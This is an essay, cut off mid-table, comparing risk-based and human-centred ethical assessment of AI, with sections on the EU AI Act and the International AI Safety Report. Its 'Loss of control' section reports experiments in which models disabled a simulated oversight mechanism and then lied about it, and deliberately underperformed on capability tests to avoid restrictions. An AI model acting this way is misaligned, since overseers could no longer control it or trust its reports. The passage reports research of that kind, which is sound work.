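# Risk-oriented and anthropological frameworks for the ethical assessment of artificial intelligence

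## What the two frameworks are and what each asks

Ethical assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) means judging whether people should build or use an AI system, and on what conditions. Legislators, standards bodies, companies, ethics councils, churches and philosophers all do this, mostly in one of two ways. In a risk-oriented framework, the assessor identifies the harms a system may cause, estimates their likelihood and severity, and sets duties or limits accordingly. In an anthropological framework, the assessor starts from an account of the human being and asks how a technology changes human life and self-understanding, including people's judgement, responsibility for their actions, relationships and dignity. Dignity here means the worth a person has simply as a person, which nobody may trade against benefits.

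Several authors make a similar distinction under other labels, and the two names used here are not a fixed pair in the literature. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) contrasts the "optimizing mindset" of many computer scientists and economists with a "humanistic" ethics that allows for many values and gives weight to procedures as well as outcomes, and to people taking part in decisions. He argues against preference-based utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that best fulfils people's preferences overall. A risk assessor need not believe that, so his contrast only partly overlaps with this one. Danielsen and Roeser make the narrower criticism that mainstream risk assessment pays too little attention to moral and relational values and to human flourishing. Other writers distinguish outcome-oriented from meaning-oriented ethics.

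### Two senses of "anthropology"

In English, "anthropology" usually means the study of human societies through fieldwork, and some writing on AI ethics uses the word in this sense. Royer (2020), in *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI*, recommends ethnographic observation of the settings where people design and use algorithms, and notes that trust in government and the importance of privacy vary from place to place.

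The anthropological framework takes its name from philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what a human being is. In 1798, Immanuel Kant separated what nature makes of human beings from what they, as free agents, make of themselves, or can and should make of themselves. Philosophical anthropology became a named discipline in Germany in the 1920s. The Helmuth Plessner Society's *Introduction* to the field distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, the approach of Max Scheler, Helmuth Plessner and Arnold Gehlen, from the broad sense relevant here, which draws on many schools and neighbouring sciences. The society counts AI among the four most important challenges now facing the field, because AI's models of cognition are partly replacing older conceptions of the human mind.

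The two disciplines can help each other. An ethnographer can record what nurses do when a screen shows them a recommendation. A philosopher can then ask whether a nurse who works like that is still exercising judgement, and whether it matters if she is not.

### The risk-oriented method

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical meanings of "risk", two of which are important for AI. One is the probability of an unwanted event. The other is the event's expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. Risk analysts adopted the latter meaning after a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and it is now standard in many disciplines. For AI, *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.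 It is part of a framework that NIST is revising. The EU's AI Act defines risk similarly.

A risk-oriented assessment begins with identifying hazards, or sources of possible harm, such as a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses. Assessors also look at exposure (who comes into contact with the hazard) and vulnerability (how easily those people come to harm). *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations and found that most cover all three.

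The assessor then estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk. These estimates are fairly reliable for a machine part with a long service record, but for a new kind of part they are expert guesses, and most advanced AI is closer to the new part. NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, and that people can game a metric or choose one that ignores differences between groups. It also notes that an assessor who cannot measure a risk has no grounds for calling it either high or low.

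The assessor then compares the estimate with a threshold, a level of risk or capability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. This threshold has to be decided separately, because the calculation gives only the level of risk. NIST does not set one. It leaves "risk tolerance", the readiness to bear risk in pursuit of an objective, to organisations and the laws and norms that bind them. It does say that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risk is present, developers should stop safely until they can manage the risk sufficiently. For systems that assist or replace people, the assessor also compares the system's performance with that of people doing the same task unaided. NIST calls this unaided human performance the human baseline and acknowledges that it is hard to establish, since machines carry out tasks differently from humans.

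If the risk is too high, the assessor looks for ways to mitigate it. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard altogether, for example by replacing a flammable material, because something nobody foresaw can always set off a hazard that remains. Otherwise they add barriers, which work best when they fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. A single fire could destroy all three, so the chance that they all fail is higher than one in a billion. A human supervisor of an AI system is also a barrier, but a supervisor who has learned to rely on the system may not be independent of it.

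Finally, the assessor documents the residual risk that remains after mitigation and reassesses the system in use. Car airbags show why reassessment is necessary. Before their mass introduction around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers reduced these only by analysing real accidents.

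### Expected harm and what the sum assumes

An assessor who wants a single figure for a whole system can calculate its expected harm:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of harm i over a stated period, sᵢ is its severity, and the sum covers every harm on the assessor's list. Many practical assessments apply the same idea without the multiplication, placing each risk on a grid of likelihood against severity.

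The sum depends on which harms are listed, and a harm that nobody thought of adds nothing to it. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event. Knowing the chance that an electrical system will fail, for example, is not enough to know the chance of a fire or an electrocution.

The formula also requires a common scale for severity, on which harms add up. If every death counts equally, a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die comes to 0.0005 expected deaths, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies comes to 0.001, so the formula ranks the first risk as smaller. Many people would rather avoid the larger disaster, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a reasonable attitude that the formula rules out.

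The formula also doesn't account for how risk is distributed. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death gives 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each gives 1.0. An assessor following the formula would therefore choose the first option, which concentrates the risk on one person.

The risk calculation also has no term for consent, intention or responsibility. Deliberately dropping a brick on somebody from a high building is a different act from dropping one without checking who is below, and the difference is not obviously one of probability.

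Dignity is a particularly awkward case. If an assessor gives its violation a finite severity, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, which contradicts the definition of dignity. If the severity is infinite, every option with any chance of a violation, however small, has infinite expected harm, and the formula can no longer rank those options against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and goods without a common measure among the four main challenges to expected-utility theory, the general form of this reasoning. The other two are imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The difficulty also arises in regulation. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) trace the main problems of risk-based AI law to the fact that it has to deal with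 risks to fundamental rights.

Risk theorists recognise these problems and have proposed changes. One is to examine the act of imposing a risk, including who imposes it and how the benefits are distributed. On this view, a driver may expose neighbours to some danger if, in a fair exchange, they may expose the driver to the same. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) applies similar thinking to surgical robots and robotaxis. People who bear a system's risks but have no say in decisions about it depend on those who do, and are therefore at risk of domination. These changes bring risk analysis much closer to anthropological questions, but it still starts from possible harm to somebody.

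### The anthropological method

Philosophers who assess technology in this way rarely set out their procedure as a sequence, but it is possible to reconstruct one.

The assessor first states an account of the human being. Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing deep learning*, argue that every assessment of AI already rests on such an account, usually unstated, and that the humanities should make it explicit. Their own account is that human beings are living, embodied creatures who understand the world through their bodies and their surroundings. They contrast this with what they call "computer-anthropology", the picture of a person as an information processor that happens to run on a brain. *Naturalism and philosophical anthropology* (2016) summarises two other accounts from the older German tradition, Gehlen's view that humans are naturally "deficient" beings who need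 artificial institutions to survive, and Scheler's view that persons have a spiritual side which is not reducible to the organic. In assessing a reliable machine, a follower of Gehlen would probably see another support for a creature that has always needed them, while a follower of Scheler would want to know which personal acts people were handing over to it.

The second step is to identify the human activity that the system enters and describe it properly, because a bad description can decide the assessment's outcome in advance. Tasioulas criticises the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors for treating a bail decision as essentially a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. That description makes bail seem an obvious job for an algorithm, but judges may also need to consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants.

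The assessor then asks what the system replaces, what it trains people to do, and what is lost. The changes can be good. Segessenmann and colleagues use the old example of a blind person who feels the pavement at the tip of the cane to show that a tool can become part of how someone perceives the world. Other changes are harder to welcome. If automation removes large numbers of jobs, a basic income can replace the wages, but Tasioulas argues that it cannot by itself replace the activity, because people live well by engaging in worthwhile pursuits and not by passively receiving benefits.

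The last step is to judge whether people should want the change. Tasioulas compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right, and it may matter little whether a doctor or a program produced it, so an anthropological assessment can support automation in such a case. A defendant sentenced by a robot judge loses something even if the sentence is less biased, because the judge is not a fellow citizen who can answer for the decision.

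The method's weak point is its first step. Segessenmann and colleagues infer from their embodied account that AI that can feel is not coming soon, and that worrying about the suffering of artificial agents distracts from more realistic dangers. A functionalist, who thinks a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, would reject the premise and therefore the change of priorities. Segessenmann and colleagues call the point highly contested, and no measurement is likely to settle it soon. Assessors can reduce their dependence on it by relying on modest claims that most accounts share, such as that people need practice to keep a skill or that someone must be able to answer for a decision, though these claims support fewer conclusions.

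### An invented example: the triage program

In a hypothetical hospital, a program does triage, sorting arriving patients by urgency, and nurses supervise it. All the figures that follow are invented.

The program assesses 100,000 patients a year and wrongly downgrades 0.2% of them, or 200 people. Of these, 5%, or 10 people, come to serious harm because they wait too long. Unaided staff wrongly downgrade 0.3% of patients, or 300 people, and 15 of them come to serious harm, five more than with the program. If serious harm from a wrong downgrade is the only item on the list and the threshold is "no worse than the staff", the program passes.

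A careful risk assessor would also check how the errors are distributed. Suppose 10,000 of the patients speak the hospital's language poorly, and the program wrongly downgrades 1.1% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. The total is still 200 errors (110 plus 90), but an average of 5.5 people a year in the smaller group now suffer serious harm, compared with 1.5 under staff who err equally often with everyone. Serious harm falls by a third overall but more than triples in this group. Risk methods can detect this only if someone thinks to split the data by group.

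The anthropological assessor asks whether the nurses keep their judgement. Triage is a skill, and a nurse who confirms the program's category several hundred times a week gets little practice at forming her own. The risk calculation can include part of this loss. If one patient in ten arrives while the program is down, and the nurses' error rate has doubled to 0.6%, serious harm comes to 9 people with the program running and 3 without it. The total of 12 is still fewer than 15. The nurses' error rate would have to reach 1.2%, four times its original level, before the advantage disappeared. On these figures the loss of skill is tolerable as a risk, but the calculation doesn't settle whether a hospital should want nurses who can no longer do triage. That question bears on what nursing is, whether experienced nurses can teach beginners, and whether anyone on the ward could notice that the program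 had gone wrong.

When a nurse wrongly downgrades a patient on her own judgment, the family can ask her why. If she used the program, she may say that she followed its recommendation, the hospital may say that it bought an approved product, and the manufacturer may say that the nurse had the final word. The family may receive adequate compensation and still find nobody who made the decision and can give reasons for it.

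The remaining question is whether the patient is still addressed as a person. A frightened man with chest pain used to tell somebody what was wrong. If he now types symptoms into a terminal and receives a coloured wristband, the sorting may be more accurate, but nobody has listened to him. Some patients will not mind, but for others that first conversation is part of being cared for.

Tasioulas's comparison suggests that these objections are weaker here than they would be in a courtroom. Triage is largely a matter of getting the medical facts right, and sparing five people serious harm counts for a lot against concerns about a nurse's craft. But triage also decides whose need comes first, so it is more than diagnosis. A sensible anthropological verdict might be to use the program only if nurses record their own category before they see the program's, a named clinician answers for each decision,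 and someone speaks with every patient. If these conditions add one minute per patient, the hospital needs about 1,670 more nursing hours a year, and the risk assessor will want to know which other patients lose those hours.

### The differences side by side

| | Risk-oriented framework | Anthropological framework |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of possible harms | An account of what human beings are |
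| Evidence used | Error rates, tests, incident records, expert estimates | Descriptions of practices, lived experience, philosophical argument, fieldwork |
| Kind of verdict | Acceptable, acceptable with safeguards, or unacceptable | A change people should or should not want, and why |
| Typical dangers | Injury, discrimination, misuse, large accidents | Loss of judgement, evasion of responsibility, thinner relationships, damage to dignity |
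| Typical blind spot | Gradual changes in which no single harmful event occurs | Size and frequency of harms; dependence on a contested view of human nature |

Both columns describe ideal types, simplified to make the difference easier to see. Few real assessments fit either one exactly, and most lean to one side. Of the 16 risk frameworks that Xia and colleagues examined, 11 state their guiding principles, and all 11 consider "human-centred values", which the study links to human rights and dignity. Risk assessment thus already includes anthropological concerns, usually as one more category of harm to identify and mitigate. European policy also mixes the two. Battaglia argues that the European approach to AI ethics, including its risk-based regulation, tends to reaffirm a view of the world with human beings at its centre. Anthropological assessment also draws on risk assessment. The German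 Ethics Council organises its judgement of AI around "human authorship", people's ability to act for reasons and to answer for what they do, but an assessor who applies that idea to a hospital's AI program still needs to know how often the program is wrong.

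## The EU AI Act: duties graded by risk

NIST's framework is voluntary, but the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes much of the same procedure a legal duty. It covers providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems in their work. Its definition of risk, like NIST's, combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Risk levels*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sums up the approach as stricter regulation for riskier applications.

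The legislators sorted uses of AI into tiers in advance. To find out which rules apply, a company only has to work out which tier its system belongs to, not calculate a risk figure. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes this as a top-down approach to risk, because the legislators made the assessment themselves instead of leaving it to others case by case.

### The four tiers

The top tier, in Article 5, consists of banned practices. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited companies and authorities from marketing or using AI systems for:

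- manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or out-of-context bad treatment;
- predicting from profiling or personality traits alone whether someone will commit a crime;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV;
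- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as images of faces;
- identifying people in public spaces in real time for law enforcement, except in cases such as a search for missing persons or an imminent threat to life.

The next tier is "high-risk" AI. A system can qualify as a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as a lift, or by serving one of the purposes listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. High-risk systems are legal, but providers and deployers must meet detailed requirements.

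The next tier down covers systems with transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists impersonation, fraud, and large-scale misinformation and manipulation among the dangers these duties address. A high-risk system can also have transparency duties.

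Everything else is largely unregulated. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the vast majority of AI applications, such as spam filters, personalised product suggestions and computer games, pose no particular risk.

### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company first has to check the Act's list of banned practices, which does not include ranking CVs. The software would be illegal if it also scored candidates' faces for enthusiasm in video interviews, because the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extend the ban on emotion recognition at work to job applicants.

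Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The ranking program profiles candidates because it uses personal data to predict how well they will do a job, so it is high-risk.

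Article 9 then requires the provider to carry out the usual steps of a risk assessment and to repeat them for as long as the system is in use. The provider must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. It must do so for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, for example by an employer who automatically rejects every applicant ranked below twentieth. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify what level of discrimination risk is acceptable.

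Other articles require good training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that its overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This resembles the concern about the triage nurse's judgement in the hospital example. But the Act treats the overseer mainly as a safeguard against errors. A personnel department that can no longer judge applicants without software doesn't breach the Act as long as the oversight works.

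The provider of recruitment software checks its own compliance, without an outside body, and registers the system in an EU database. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the software and tell applicants and workers' representatives that it is in use. People affected by high-risk systems can complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of individual decisions, according to Eduverse's online edition of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

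### The computing threshold for general-purpose models

The tiers work less well for a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, because it has no single use to classify. The legislators therefore wrote separate rules for these models. Every provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Some of these models have "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most powerful capabilities and can spread widely through society. Their providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and test it, including with simulated attacks.

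The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above it.

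Computing power is a rough indicator of a model's capability, not a measure of the probability or severity of harm. Its main advantage is that a provider can estimate it before training is finished. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users. Even so, Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. AI developers' own safety policies mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, which is more directly related to the danger than computing power but harder to measure.

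### Do the bans rest on dignity or on risk?

Official explanations of the bans appeal both to risk and to fundamental rights and values. The Commission's guidelines classify the banned practices as unacceptable risks. But *Recital 28*, one of the Act's numbered statements of reasons, bases the bans on respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and fundamental rights. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* also describes practices that "inherently violate" fundamental rights. If a practice is inherently a violation, an assessor doesn't need to know how often it leads to further harm.

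The EU AI Act bans manipulative AI systems out of concern for people's autonomy, but only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that tricks a user into watching a film he would never have chosen impairs his free choice, but it is probably still legal under this article. *Recital 29* widens the ban somewhat, since the harm may build up over time and the provider need not have intended it.

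The ban on social scoring has no such condition. It applies when a score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from. For example, it would apply to a welfare office that treated claimants worse because of their record as library users. Recital 31 refers to dignity and equality as well as to discrimination and exclusion. The treatment is wrong because it is unfair, and the size of the loss matters less. Authorities still have to judge whether the treatment is out of proportion, which is a matter of degree.

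The ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools is the clearest case of one that does not depend on proof of harm. In recital 44, the legislators cite the weak scientific basis of these systems and the danger of discrimination, objections that would weaken if the technology improved. They also cite the systems' intrusiveness and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which better technology wouldn't fix. A program that read a worker's mood perfectly would be more intrusive than one that often got it wrong. Since the ban has no exception for accurate systems, intrusiveness and the imbalance of power seem to be the main reasons for it.

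A shop, however, may use emotion recognition on its customers if it informs them and follows the rules for high-risk systems. If reading emotions from faces violated dignity in itself, the place would not matter. The ban in workplaces and schools is easier to explain as protection for people who can't easily refuse.

In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which added two more bans. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the ban on intimate images followed an outcry over the chatbot Grok, which had briefly allowed users of the platform X to make such pictures, including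 fake images of the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini.

The legislators justify these bans by citing a "severe risk" to victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, and the scale of abuse that the technology makes possible. An intimate image is lawful under this ban if the person shown freely and explicitly consented to it, but an identical image made without that consent is unlawful. The rules differ for providers and deployers. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, not by producing it accidentally. These cases therefore depend on consent and intention, which the expected-harm formula leaves out.

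For providers of general image tools, the law is much more like ordinary risk regulation. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that a system's ability to produce such images does not by itself trigger the ban. A provider is liable if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

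### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out an impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council that ranks applicants with the program described above therefore has to do the assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same program doesn't.

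The assessment must contain:

- a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups whom the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a complaints procedure.

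The deployer sends the results to the supervising authority and updates the assessment if the facts change. Under the Omnibus, it can reuse relevant parts of any impact assessment that data protection law already requires, and the Commission's AI Office is to provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool.

The list goes beyond a technical test by requiring the deployer to identify who is affected and how. But a deployer can complete it without considering whether the activity should involve AI at all. The council would describe how the system might discriminate against older applicants and who handles complaints, but would not have to consider whether applicants are owed a human reader. Article 27 is also narrower than the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, which includes effects on democracy and the rule of law.

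### The law in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, and its main effect was to postpone them. The new timetable is as follows.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; fines for banned practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
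| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including the Article 27 assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The seller of the ranking program thus has another year before the high-risk duties begin, and possibly longer. A high-risk system already on the market by then has to comply only once its design changes significantly, and this exception also covers new copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged 2027 program for years. If a system is intended for public authorities, they and the provider must comply by August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

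The new bans carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On the day they took effect, the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Act does not cover private individuals who make such images for purely personal purposes, though they may be committing a crime under national law.

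Enforcement has been weak so far. A year after the original bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action under them. UA.News cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on 2 December 2026. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their regulators fifteen months after the deadline.

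### The criticism of risk tiers

Many critics object that the tiers are political choices presented as measurements. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who list five tasks in any risk-based system. The regulator must define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories and allocate resources by category. The first two tasks are value judgements. Once the regulator has decided to protect public health, European meat inspectors can test a carcass for Salmonella, but there is no comparable test for the risk that a ranking program poses to equality. Fry argues that the choice of what to count tends to follow dominant ideas about whose interests matter, and so leaves out marginalised groups.

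Ebers, by contrast, supports risk-based regulation but thinks the Act isn't a good example of it, because it relies too little on empirical evidence, fixes its categories in advance and leaves out the benefits of AI. For example, recruitment software that discriminates less than human recruiters falls into the same tier as software that discriminates more. The Omnibus also gives the critics some support. Legislators delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, without requiring evidence that the systems had become less dangerous.

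Another objection is that the Act treats rights as quantities. Suppose the ranking program handles 10,000 applications and marks down 50 women because of career breaks, while human recruiters would have marked down 80. A risk assessor can count this as an improvement, but each of the 50 has still suffered discrimination, and sparing 30 other women does not justify it. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, which helps explain the problem. An "acceptable" residual risk makes sense for a lift, because cables have some failure rate, but it is much harder to define for equal treatment.

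The objection is strong, but it has less force than it may seem to, because European courts also balance rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate limits on most rights as long as their essence remains intact. Dignity is the main exception, since the Charter declares it inviolable. The Act's bans give dignity some protection by ruling out certain practices without any balancing. For high-risk systems, however, Article 9 does not specify which effects on dignity a provider may never accept as residual risk.

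The most important objection for an anthropological assessment concerns changes that can't be counted as harms. If most large employers use similar ranking programs, applicants will learn to write for software, recruiters will get less practice at judging people, and a person whom one program rates badly may be shut out everywhere. It is hard to say whom each change harms or how likely the harm is. Fry similarly argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties rather than calculable risks. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and no single provider can do much about a whole industry's effect on how people look for work. In the lowest tier, nobody has to examine such effects, though years of personalised product suggestions, each trivial on its own, may change how people form their tastes.

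### The defence

Defenders of the Act's risk-based approach argue that it keeps regulation proportionate. Rules for every conceivable effect of every system would apply to spam filters as well as police software, and regulators have limited staff. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act using an older principle from safety engineering, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider must keep reducing a risk until the burden of further measures would far outweigh their benefit, and must do more where harms are severe or uncertain. This gives "acceptable" a more definite meaning, though a court would still have to decide what is reasonable when the harm is discrimination.

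Defenders can answer the charge that the tiers are political by arguing that a parliament is the right place for such choices. Companies can see from a published list what they have to do, and the list is open to criticism and amendment. The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they pose risks comparable to those of the uses already listed, and the legislators added the ban on non-consensual intimate images less than two years after the original bans took effect.

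The Act also creates duties that authorities can check. They can ask the seller of the ranking program for its test results, logs and risk file, and fine the company if these are missing. It is much less clear how they would verify that a company had respected the human capacity for judgement. The record of the first bans shows that regulators can be slow to enforce even checkable duties, but slow enforcement would be a problem for any law, and vaguer duties would make the regulators' work harder.

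The last argument for this approach is that people can accept it while disagreeing about human nature. The EU has 27 member states and no common philosophy. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian can all agree that an employer should know a program's error rates before using it to reject people, even if they could never agree on what a person is. This is an advantage over an assessment that begins with a contested account of the human being. The Act is not completely neutral, however, because its bans rely on dignity, which it doesn't define. The legislators could leave the word undefined because they attached it to specific practices that few people wanted to defend. The word alone would not settle disputes about a more divisive practice, such as replacing a human interviewer with a program that discriminates less.

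## The International AI Safety Report and the danger thresholds of AI developers

The AI Act's tiers fit general-purpose models poorly, and the fullest risk-oriented assessment of AI so far covers only these models. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park because they wanted a shared scientific account of what the models can do and what harm they may cause. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, the same month as a Vatican note on AI that starts from human nature rather than risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

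Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. The countries include China but not the United States, where developers built most of the notable models of 2024. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations.

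An early version of the report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), defined risk much as NIST and the AI Act do. Few risks of advanced AI have a long enough record to supply reliable probabilities, so the report accepts several kinds of evidence. It draws on robust data for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, and on laboratory experiments, modelling and theoretical argument for dangers from future models. It also uses forecasts and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration. The first edition acknowledged that its contributors still disagreed on several questions, some of them major.

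The models change faster than a yearly publication can follow. The team therefore issued an interim update in October 2025, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the chair.

### Eight risks in three groups

The 2026 edition covers eight risks:

- malicious use: crime with AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions: unreliable output and loss of control;
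- systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

Malicious use involves a person who intends harm, and a malfunction involves a system that does something its makers did not want. A systemic risk comes from the widespread use of AI across society and can arise without either, even when every user gets what they asked for. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" in a different sense.

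The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where scientific understanding is weakest. They left the broader questions to others, including a UN scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible, but a minister who read only the 2026 edition would learn little about the discrimination in recruitment that the AI Act is meant to prevent.

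### Loss of control

Of the eight risks, loss of control is the furthest from ordinary product safety. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. For loss of control to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to.

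The relevant capabilities include deceiving overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to switch the system off. Researchers have seen simple versions of these in the laboratory. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

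The propensity is harder to study. A model is "misaligned" if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Training can cause this by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. During training, it had behaved exactly like an agent that had learned to seek the coin.

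People decide the setting in which an AI system is deployed. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to escape control, but an agent with access to cloud computing has more, and one that runs part of a power grid could do more damage.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios. They also limited this category to active loss of control. A test for deception or sabotage would not detect the passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens even if no system resists it. Other researchers describe a similar process as gradual disempowerment.

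### From a danger to a threshold

Developers have to turn these broad dangers into something they can test. Twelve companies published or updated policies for doing so in 2025, and most of these policies follow roughly the same procedure. The developer first writes a threat model, an account of how a person or the system itself could cause a particular harm. It then identifies which capability would enable that harm and builds a test for it. Finally, it sets a threshold and commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues call this an "if-then commitment". Developers usually publish the test results in a system card, which also describes the model's training and limitations.

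The policies differ in the dangers they cover and in what happens at the highest level. These five examples show the policies as Bengio and colleagues described them in early 2026. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer | Dangers covered | Response at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Halt development until safeguards meet a set standard |
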